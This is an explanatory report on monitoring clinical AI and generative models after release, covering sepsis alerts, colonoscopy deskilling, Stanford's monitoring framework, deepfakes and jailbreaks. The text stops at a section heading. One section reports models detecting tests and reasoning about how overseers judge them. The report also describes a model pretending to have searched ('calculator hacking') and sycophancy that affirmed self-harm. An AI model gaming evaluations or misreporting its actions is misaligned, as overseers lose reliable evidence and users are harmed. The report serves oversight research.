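# Monitoring clinical AI and generative models after release: finding and fixing harms that appear in use

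## What monitoring after release means and why testing beforehand falls short

Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system or its effects after the system enters real use. Examples include a hospital checking every month whether its software still identifies the sickest patients, and a company counting how often its chatbot gives dangerous instructions. Engineers monitored ordinary software long before modern AI, but their tools cover only a small part of the monitoring an AI system requires. An AI system can cause harm without producing any error messages, because its effects depend heavily on who uses it, where, and what they do with the output.

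The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, reads a patient's record, keeps updating a risk score, and warns staff when the score is high. Sepsis is a runaway response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic sells electronic record software, and 53% of the 2,203 US hospitals in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reported using it. Epic is the provider, the party that builds or supplies the system, and each hospital that uses the system is a deployer. An ongoing concern with such a score is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how they relate to outcomes, that can make its outputs less reliable.

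People can type anything into a public chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or into an image generator that anyone can open in a browser, and some try to get output that the model's safeguards should block. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. A deepfake is a synthetic or altered image, video or recording that falsely depicts a real person.

Clinical AI and generative models each sit inside a sociotechnical system, meaning the model together with the people, workflows, institutions and platforms that shape its effects. An emergent harm is one that arises from real use and that testing before release missed. An incident report is a record from a user, company, clinician or observer that an AI system caused or nearly caused harm.

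### The NIST definition and its six categories

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest official attempt to define the field. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. The report defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system goes into at least partial operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement in that period, whether continuous or occasional.

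They give monitoring three purposes: to confirm that the system works reliably and as expected in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs and drift, and to detect unexpected consequences of putting AI into a new or changing context. They then divide the work into six categories, each shown here with a question that someone monitoring a sepsis score or a generative model might ask.

| Category | What it measures | A question a monitor would ask |
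|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does the sepsis score rank this year's patients as well as last year's? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | How many scores came late last night because laboratory results were missing? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do nurses read the warning or click past it? |
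| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Which jailbreaks are getting past the chatbot's safeguards this week? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Are customers making images that the terms of service forbid? |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties of the system with wide effects downstream | Are sexual deepfakes of schoolchildren becoming more common? |

The last row fits awkwardly. Rao and colleagues limit their scope, "for tractability", to the system and the components it directly interacts with, and leave out indicators of what is happening in society. But a deepfake causes harm in group chats or on social networks unconnected to the generator. Finding that harm requires measuring outside NIST's boundary, so the broader definition, which includes effects, is more useful for generative models.

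The document is based on expert opinion. The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and it reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers under the same headings. The document is therefore a good guide to what practitioners worry about, but it cannot show how common each problem is or which monitoring method works best.

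Its main finding is that, although everyone agreed on the need for monitoring, best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are still what Rao and colleagues call "nascent". One attendee complained, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published papers, so researchers may have neglected the part practitioners find hardest.

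Hospitals also evaluate their models inconsistently. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that among US hospitals using machine learning in 2024, 70.7% evaluated accuracy for all or most of their models, 56.9% checked for bias, and 58.1% did any evaluation and monitoring after putting a model into service. Roughly four in ten therefore relied on what was known beforehand.

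### Why tests before release cannot settle the matter

Better testing before release would not remove the need for monitoring afterward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they perform in the world. The gap has several distinct causes, and better tests would address only some of them.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public and randomly assigned them to get help either from a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or from any source they liked. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. The researchers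 reviewed 30 of the exchanges and found participants giving incomplete or wrong information and models sometimes giving misleading answers (Nature Asia, 2026). Existing benchmarks and tests with simulated users had not predicted the failure. Much stronger models have come out since, so the exact figures are out of date. But the problem arose in the exchanges between people and models, and testing a model alone does not examine those exchanges, however capable the model is.

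*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) shows that a model's output also depends on how people access it and whether it can search the web. Benchmarks usually query models through a programming interface that most of the public never sees. Measured safety also varies with the format of the test, by about 5 to 20 percentage points in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026).

A similar problem arises across hospitals, because patients and record-keeping differ from place to place. The usual measure of performance is the AUROC, which shows how well a model ranks cases by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations of the first Epic Sepsis Model that ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes one large academic center where the model scored 0.63 and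 missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled such studies for several of the company's tools and found performance lower, and much more variable, than Epic's own figures. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that version 2 performs better, but that its performance still varies widely between institutions.

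Generative models add a difficulty that conventional risk scores mostly lack, because the same prompt can produce different answers. A tester who gets one safe reply can't assume that later replies to the same prompt will be safe. Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A trial of 1 million conversations would have only about a one in ten chance of including such a failure, and a popular chatbot will soon reach 10 million conversations.

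Attackers make this worse because they search for rare failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites a competition whose entrants found over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in production. It also points out that the worst behavior a test uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Tests can also miss failures that involve no attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed that GPT-4o had become so sycophantic that it affirmed unhealthy behavior in some users, including self-harm.

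The conditions in which a model is used also change after release. A hospital may replace its laboratory equipment or start admitting a different mix of patients. A chatbot may gain new tools, or its users may start asking about new events. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT. For the median category, the rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and its successor. The reverse was true for the categories that varied most, and OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during this time, which makes the comparison less clear. A rate measured on release day is a poor guide to the rate three months later, even if the model hasn't been replaced.

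People also change, partly in response to the system. Clinicians who get too many warnings start to ignore them (alarm fatigue). Others defer to the algorithm even when their own judgment would have been right (automation bias). *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds uses that emerge only after launch, with Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as the example. These habits and uses take time to develop, so they are not yet present when a system is tested before release.

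### Models that can tell a test from real use

The last reason applies only to language models, which, unlike a sepsis score, can detect signs that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own behavior and label each one as a test or as ordinary use. It labeled 98.9 to 100% of the runs in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

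A model that can recognize a test does not necessarily behave differently in one. More worrying is how often the model reasoned about how its overseers would judge it, which the researchers call metagaming. This appeared in roughly 62 to 76% of samples from alignment tests and in 0.12% of production traffic. Casper and Mindermann report that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much awareness of being tested in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment.

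The general size of the effect remains uncertain because results are sensitive to how it is measured. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of model used to write the "real use" transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in results and could change the ranking of models. Prompts that worked well for eliciting one model's awareness of being tested did little better than chance on others.

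### The best case for testing

Williams and colleagues also offer the strongest reply to these criticisms of testing before release. Their method takes real conversations with the previous model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Language models then grade the replies and count instances of misbehavior. Because the prompts are real, the new model has few clues that it is being tested, and the sample reflects what people actually ask.

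The simulation works rather well. Across 60 pairings of a misbehavior with a model release, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate of disallowed content changed by half or more, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But some predictions were far off. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was also no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

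Much of that error came from mismatches between the simulated environment and the real one, and engineers can probably fix those. Two limits look harder to remove. The method runs on conversations from an earlier release, and only measurement after the next release can show whether its forecasts were right, so it depends on monitoring both releases. Its data also end with the model's reply, so they don't show whether the user believed the reply, acted on it or came to harm.

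### Who can see what

Finding those later steps depends on who holds the information. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort this information into three kinds: where companies have built a model into products, how people use those products, and what impacts and incidents follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adopts the same division. Whoever hosts the model usually holds the first kind, and whoever runs the application usually holds the second, but no particular party holds the third.

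| Party | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model's design and test results; for a chatbot it hosts itself, prompts and outputs too | What people do with an output; often, how customers use the model inside their own products |
| Deployer | Local inputs, warnings, staff responses and outcomes in its own records | The model's training data and workings; what happens to patients who go elsewhere |
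| Platform | Posts, shares and complaints | The prompt, the generator and sometimes the fact that an image is fake |
| Regulator | What companies must report or choose to share | Everyday use, and harms that nobody reports |
| Affected person | The harm itself | Which system was involved, why it failed and who else it hurt |

Epic knows how its sepsis score works, but it learns of a missed case only if the hospital reports it. The hospital has the score and the chart, but if it sent the patient home and another hospital admitted them two days later, it may never learn the outcome. The family knows that the diagnosis came late but may not know that software was involved.

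The evidence is even more scattered when the harm comes from a deepfake. The company running the generator can see the uploaded photograph and the altered one, but not what happens to them after the user saves the file. The social network receives the picture with no record of how it was made. The girl in the picture knows what happened to her but usually cannot say which tool was used. Casper and Mindermann cite a Unicef figure that no provider could have obtained from its logs: 1.2 million children across 11 countries disclosed that someone had manipulated their images into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year.

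When a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, the provider loses nearly all the information listed in its row of the table. Stein and colleagues note that cloud companies still see some of the use, but a person running the model at home is both host and user. One participant in the NIST workshops said, "Open-weight models are harder to monitor and impossible to retract."

Pooling the parties' information is the obvious remedy, but it faces mostly legal and commercial obstacles. Activity logs contain personal data that a company often cannot lawfully share without consent. Providers have promised business customers confidentiality, and data on who uses a model, and for what, is valuable to competitors. In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and system stability while the organizations that adopt a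 product track workflow and user safety, but acknowledges that data silos may hinder this. Stein and colleagues want governments to combine the information because governments can compel reporting, as the EU's AI Act already does for serious incidents. They also warn that commercial interests have conflicted with public safety where governments have promised companies full confidentiality. "Who should do monitoring?" was among the questions at the NIST workshops, and Rao and colleagues list it as still open.

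## Mapping the people, workflows and institutions around the model

Teams need to work out what to monitor before they can decide who should monitor it. The first step is to map the system around the model, showing who acts on each output, how that action could lead to harm, and what trace it would leave. Teams that skip this step tend to measure whatever the software already logs, which is mostly information about the software itself.

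### Leveson's hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), devised by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, is a well-developed way to draw such a map that comes from safety engineering. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) contrasts it with the older method of splitting a system into parts, estimating how often each part fails, and combining the estimates. The older method works well for electromechanical equipment but poorly for software and people, because accidents can happen even when every part does what its designers wanted.

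Leveson and Thomas give an example involving car ferries in Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the parked cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived, even though nothing had broken. Leveson and Thomas call safety an emergent property because it arises from how the parts interact, so inspecting the parts one at a time won't show whether the system is safe.

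STPA has four steps, which Thomas (2020) sets out in *STPA Introduction*. For a sepsis alert they would go roughly like this:

1. Name the losses to prevent (a patient dies of treatable sepsis) and the hazards that lead to them (a septic patient goes untreated for hours).
2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives commands, to whom, and what feedback comes back. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts people, teams, programs and AI agents all as possible controllers.
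3. Take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways: a necessary command never comes, a dangerous one does, a safe one comes too early or too late, or one stops too soon or goes on too long.
4. Write out the loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would do that.

Often the explanation is that the controller misunderstands what is going on. Pilots at one university kept breaking the brake pedals in a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the small dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so the pilots kept pressing. Blaming the pilots or buying stronger pedals would have left that cause in place. A nurse who never learns which of the alerts they dismissed were correct is in much the same position, and a map that includes feedback shows where it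 is missing.

Each loss scenario also suggests something to measure, so the method is useful for systems already in service. Leveson and Thomas write that STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost, though they are not neutral judges. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies the method to software built on machine learning, calls it labor-intensive and dependent on experts. Engineers have only recently begun using it on frontier AI, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). STPA also lists ways things could go wrong without indicating how often they do.

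### A map for a hospital alert

Here is a shortened map for a sepsis score like Epic's. A real one would have more rows, and the hospital's own staff would have to fill them in, because the details differ from ward to ward.

| Step | Who or what acts | How harm could follow | Signal it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data reach the score | Nurses, laboratory, record software | A late blood result keeps the score low | Share of scores with missing or old inputs |
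| The alert goes out | Alert software | It reaches a nurse whose shift has ended | Delivery logs; alerts nobody opened |
| Someone reads it | Nurse | After many false alarms, the nurse dismisses a true one | Dismissals and response times, by ward and hour |
| Someone decides on treatment | Doctor | The doctor treats a patient without sepsis, or takes a low score as reassurance and waits | Antibiotic orders; charts of septic patients who had no alert |
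| Treatment reaches the patient | Pharmacy, ward staff | The order sits in a queue | Time from order to first dose |
| Someone sets the threshold | Hospital committee | The committee keeps an old threshold after the patients change | Alerts per 100 patients; date of the last review |

False reassurance is the hardest of these to catch. When a doctor glances at a low score and decides to wait, the system may record nothing, so somebody has to read the charts of patients whom the alert missed, or ask the doctors. In the antibiotic row, the problem is that treatment prompted by an alert changes the outcomes the hospital would use to judge that alert.

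*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after development and found such failures in practice. They included images sent to the wrong place, extra work for staff after technical failures, and one probable case of automation bias. In one study, false positives varied with the make of scanner. The most useful monitoring combined the model's own metrics with other signals, such as routing failures and user complaints. Few of the studies followed a system in live use, and the evidence was skewed toward radiology in rich countries. The review can therefore help in choosing which rows to include in a map, but it is a poor guide to how common each failure is.

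### A map for an image generator built into a social network

Much of the harm from a public generative model happens far from the person who typed the prompt, so the map has to extend further. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, draws on Leveson to separate three levels of evaluation. Capability covers what the system and its components can produce. Human interaction covers what happens when particular people use it for particular ends. Systemic impact covers effects on the institutions, economy and society around it. For misinformation, evaluators can ask whether a model produces falsehoods, whether people believe them, and whether trust in shared sources of information declines. The boundaries between levels are gradual, and researchers can work on all three at once.

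Suppose a company builds an image generator into its own social network, as xAI did with Grok on X, and the loss to prevent is a real person finding a sexual image of themselves in circulation.

| Level | Step | How harm could follow | Signal it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The generator edits an uploaded photograph | It undresses a real person despite the filter | Graded samples of outputs |
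| Human interaction | A user words the request | The user finds an innocent-sounding phrase that works, and others copy it | Bursts of near-identical prompts |
| Human interaction | The user posts the result | The image appears under the victim's own post | Generated images in replies to the person depicted |
| Human interaction | The victim complains | Moderators take days, or the victim gives up | Time from complaint to removal; abandoned complaints |
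| Systemic impact | The network recommends the post | Thousands see it, and some make their own | Views before removal; number of people targeted each day |
| Systemic impact | Copies leave the network | Classmates or employers see them, and other women stop posting photographs | Copies on other sites; surveys; accounts that go quiet |

In the third row, the editing tool and the reply button both work as designed, but together they let a user send a fake nude to the person it depicts, in front of an audience. A test of the generator alone would measure how often it produces bad images but miss how they are delivered. One advantage for monitoring is that a single company holds the prompt, the post and the complaint, and can link them.

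Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations of generative models they could find up to October 2023. Most were at the capability level, and three-quarters covered only text. They found four for audio and none for video. Those counts are now old. More recently, Casper and Mindermann wrote that the science of preventing image-based abuse is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacles are standardization, adoption and safeguards that are easy to remove. They still list measuring how often the abuse happens and how it affects children among the research priorities.

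### Where the right answer gets lost

Mapping the whole system is worth the effort because it can reveal problems that tests of the model miss. The randomized trial by Bean and colleagues is good evidence of this. The models on their own nearly always named a relevant condition, while the people using them did so only about a third of the time. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses in each of the four groups and searched the conversations for every condition the models mentioned, so we can see roughly at what point people failed to get or use the right answer.

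Some of the loss occurred because people gave the models incomplete information. In conversation with real people, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 65.7% of the time, Llama 3 67.0% and Command R+ 73.2%. In 16 of the 30 exchanges that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out something important, and in only seven of those 16 did more symptoms come up later. But more was lost after the model had given the right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that people then wrote down, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

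A provider reading its own logs would see the right condition mentioned in about two-thirds of conversations and might be satisfied, but the logs don't record what the person decides afterwards.

Participants in the control group mostly used search engines or websites they trusted, often that of the National Health Service, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used a language model (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Benchmarks and simulated users failed to predict this. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions that fewer than 20% of their users identified. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its scores on particular scenarios were unrelated to those of real people.

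The trial has limits. Its participants were paid £2.25 to read about invented illnesses, without pain or fear, and they used models from 2024. Its most striking figure is also about naming the disease, which matters less to a sick person than knowing whether to call an ambulance. On that second question, the gap between the models and their users was much smaller, and the users did about as well as the control group. The trial is therefore strong evidence that tests of a model can mislead about how well people do when using it, but weaker evidence that chatbots in 2024 made people's decisions worse.

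### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Bean and colleagues watched people use a model for a few minutes, but months of use may change the user. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

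In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that began using polyp-detection software in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, excluding the first 100 procedures at each center. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

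Their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) that remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Testing the software could not have revealed this drop, because it occurred in examinations where the software was not used.

If the AI caused the drop, comparing AI-on with AI-off examinations in the same clinic, a common way to measure the benefit of AI, could be misleading. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is about three points higher than the 22.4% on AI-off days but lower than the 28.4% before the AI was introduced. A trial that used only the AI-off comparison could therefore show a benefit when the software had only partly offset a decline it had caused.

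But there are other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested fatigue and haste as possible causes, and doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The detection rate with the AI on was 25.3%, also lower than the original rate, as one would expect if heavier workloads or different patients were reducing detection across the board. This gives his doubts some support, although the difference was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous sort) per examination hardly changed. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent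 inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were hurrying.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%, which was not significantly different from where they began. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. AI might weaken doctors' skills, with the effect wearing off after they stop using it. The Norwegian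 trial could also have missed a modest decline, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in its last phase.

Budzyń and colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating, which seems right. The practical advice is the same whoever is right. In a letter to the same journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, which becomes dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails. They want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, and to schedule regular practice with it switched off. On a map, that means adding a row for work done when the model is unavailable.

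### The case for concentrating on the model

Someone who would rather test models could cite the colonoscopy dispute in support. The outcome was easy to count, there were only four clinics, and everyone knew when the software arrived, yet one change in national screening policy made the result unclear. Linking a decline in public trust, or in teenage girls' willingness to post photographs, to a particular product will be far harder. Weidinger and colleagues concede that systemic impacts are often difficult to assess because the surrounding systems are complex and noisy. By contrast, a test of a model is easy to repeat, and a fix to a hosted model can reach every user at once.

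A stronger argument is that some harms can't be undone. Monitoring finds harm only after somebody has suffered it, and fixing the model doesn't make classmates forget a picture they have seen. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so its provider can't prevent further cases either, and Casper and Mindermann warn that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. They want developers to test for the worst misuse before release, including by deliberately retraining the model to do harm. They also want developers to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which is currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove afterward.

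Defenders of the wider view mostly accept this. Weidinger and colleagues call capability testing critical but insufficient, since the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on who receives it and why. Testing early also does not require testing the model by itself. Engineers can begin an STPA analysis while a product is still a concept, and Bean and colleagues recommend trials with human users before any public deployment in health care.

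Prevention also fails often enough that someone has to monitor models after release. Stein and colleagues point out that connecting a model to other tools can expand what it does in ways its developer didn't predict. Casper and Mindermann emphasize testing before release, but they made societal resilience a separate pillar of their 2026 research agenda because the growth in incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. El Arab and colleagues see fragile models and hospitals' uneven capacity to monitor them as linked problems, so that solving only one would leave the other.

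Introducing systems in ways that allow a comparison only partly answers the objection about attribution. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in random order. A hospital can arrange this because it controls when its doctors use AI. A social network could release an image generator in some regions before others, but outside researchers can't make it do so, and images spread between regions anyway.

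How to divide the effort should depend largely on whether the system can be withdrawn after release. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once it is published, so most of the money should go to testing before release, with testers trying hard to misuse the model. A hospital can switch off a sepsis alert within hours, and a company can change a hosted generator overnight. For those systems, the money is better spent on the neglected rows further down the map.

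## Writing the monitoring plan and counting rare harms

Mapping the system usually turns up more signals than anyone has time to watch. In a monitoring plan, a team chooses which signals to watch and commits, before any results come in, to what it will do about a bad one. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

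### What a usable plan fixes in advance

For each signal, the plan should state the metric, the data source, how often someone reviews it, the threshold that indicates a problem, who must act, and what they will do. The action may be to fix the system, restrict its use or withdraw it. Here are three lines from a possible plan for a sepsis alert, with thresholds invented for illustration.

| Metric | Data source | Review | Threshold | Who acts | Action |
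|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores calculated with missing blood results | Software logs | Daily | Above 5% two days running | IT lead on call | Fix the data feed; wards screen by hand meanwhile |
| Septic patients who got no alert | Charts of 50 septic patients chosen at random | Monthly | Above 40% | Lead sepsis doctor | Restrict the alert to wards where it still works |
| Time from arrival to first antibiotic dose in septic patients | Pharmacy records | Quarterly | No faster than before the alert, two quarters running | Chief medical officer | Withdraw the alert |

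A team can easily fill in the left side of such a table and leave the right side blank. Rao and colleagues report that one attendee at the NIST workshops found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and that another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

The team should set the threshold beforehand because someone can nearly always find an innocent explanation for one bad month, such as flu season or a new laboratory machine, and the people who built or bought the system will be inclined to believe it.

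The threshold also has to suit the sample size. Suppose the hospital reads 50 charts and finds that the score missed 20 patients, or 40%. The true share could be from about 26% to 54%. A score that misses 35% of septic patients would exceed 40% in nearly one month out of five by chance. The hospital should choose deliberately whether to read more charts, average over several months or accept some false alarms.

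False alarms also add up across metrics. A team that watches 20 metrics every week, each with a 5% chance of crossing its threshold when nothing is wrong, should expect one false alarm a week. Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to treat monitoring as formal hypothesis testing, which lets them set the false alarm rate in advance. The researchers recommend separate tests for changes in the data and for a decline in performance, since the data can change without performance declining.

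All this favors a short list of metrics, which a hospital can add to later. A long list soon contains metrics that nobody reads. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), started with AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded visits. According to UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring*, its team collected candidate measures from published studies and used a quick consensus process to choose a first set that was feasible or urgent.

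### Integrity, performance and impact at Stanford

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the framework in use at Stanford Health Care. It starts from a duty to take specific action when a system misbehaves, and it sorts the metrics into three parts:

- **System integrity:** whether the software is running without errors, and whether changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT have affected it.
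- **Performance:** whether its outputs stay accurate as medical practice, and so the input data, changes.
- **Impact:** whether clinicians and patients still benefit from it.

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) shows how the framework is applied to ChatEHR, a Stanford system that connects language models to patients' records. ChatEHR runs seven "automations", each doing one fixed task, such as looking for patients who might be suitable for hospice care.

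To monitor integrity, the team uses telemetry, the technical data a system logs while it runs, to count errors, delays and records processed. It also periodically pulls some test patients' records again and compares them with the originals, which can reveal a broken data feed even when the software reports no errors. Whenever a supplier updates or retires a language model, the team reruns the automation's test set, for which clinicians have already decided the right answers.

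The hospice tool shows why performance and impact need separate metrics. Clinicians' feedback on its suggestions was 81% positive, but only 20% of the patients they confirmed were referred to inpatient hospice care. That rate might be appropriate, since some suitable patients don't want hospice, or it might mean that the suggestions reach people who can't act on them. The feedback doesn't show which explanation is right, and a team that tracked only feedback wouldn't see the referral rate at all.

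A tool that screens for infections after surgery has a target of 10%, meaning that a trained reviewer should confirm about one flag in ten. The target is deliberately low because Stanford designed the tool to flag possible infections broadly. That level is acceptable to the infection team but would be far too low for the hospice tool, so each tool needs its own target.

The definition of a metric can also cause trouble. Another Stanford tool reads the records of patients due for surgery the next day and suggests which of them need a hospital physician to share their care with the surgeons. Shah and colleagues give it 77.9% positive feedback, but Wang, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool*, report that doctors agreed with only 58% of its flags. The figures most likely differ because the higher one also counts agreement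 about patients the tool did not flag, since overall agreement in Wang and colleagues' data was 79%. Both figures are legitimate, but if a hospital switched from one to the other, the tool's performance would appear to change suddenly even if it had stayed the same.

Stanford applies the same three parts to more conventional models. One that went live in May 2025 flags patients who may have undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that often affects the legs. Staff ask flagged patients about symptoms, and those who have them may go on to a specialist and a blood pressure test at the ankle or toe (Tsering, 2025, *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease*). Only patients who complete these steps receive a diagnosis through this workflow, so if the model misses someone, the hospital may not find out for years.

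All this evidence comes from Stanford's own staff, and nobody has compared Stanford with a similar hospital that lacks the framework. The evidence shows that a well-funded hospital can run such plans, but not that the plans catch harm sooner.

### Cost, staff and alarms that nobody owns

Keyes and colleagues name two main obstacles to monitoring. It takes effort and money, which is especially hard for health systems with limited resources, and people in the same organization may have conflicting priorities and define success differently. Stanford's ChatEHR illustrates the second obstacle. One of its automations finds patients who could move to a less intensive unit, and the hospital's finance team values it at $2.4 million or more a year in extra revenue. But Stanford has no figure for how often the clinicians who use it think it is right, because the hospital launched the automation before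 it was consistently collecting their feedback.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) warns that most health systems have neither the staff nor the funding for comprehensive monitoring. Linking a model to deaths or readmissions takes a lot of time and analytical skill. Participants in the NIST workshops had similar complaints, and added that getting even a low-risk study approved can take months. They also lacked baselines for comparison and reliable correct answers to check outputs against. Some doubted that customers would pay for monitoring, which would leave vendors with little reason to build it.

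Even when someone collects monitoring data, no one may be responsible for acting on it. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports this problem from interviews with 21 experts on medical AI. One computer scientist recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months. The error was discovered only because a researcher thought the data made no sense. Nearly all the failures interviewees described were found by chance or through improvised checks.

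Nearly everyone interviewed knew that models get worse over time, so ignorance was not the cause. Owens and colleagues suggest that some of the neglect is strategic, because the law doesn't always hold institutions liable for harms they claim not to have known about. That is hard to prove from interviews, and the sample was small and recruited partly through personal contacts. But everyone interviewed did academic research in some capacity, and the researchers found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan even at large academic institutions, so smaller hospitals are unlikely to be doing better.

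IHI reports that some organizations assign each model jointly to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. This pools their knowledge, and the three roles roughly match Stanford's three parts, but each person may assume that another is dealing with the alarm. It is safer to consult all three but name one person per metric who has to act and has the authority to switch the system off.

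### What finding nothing can rule out

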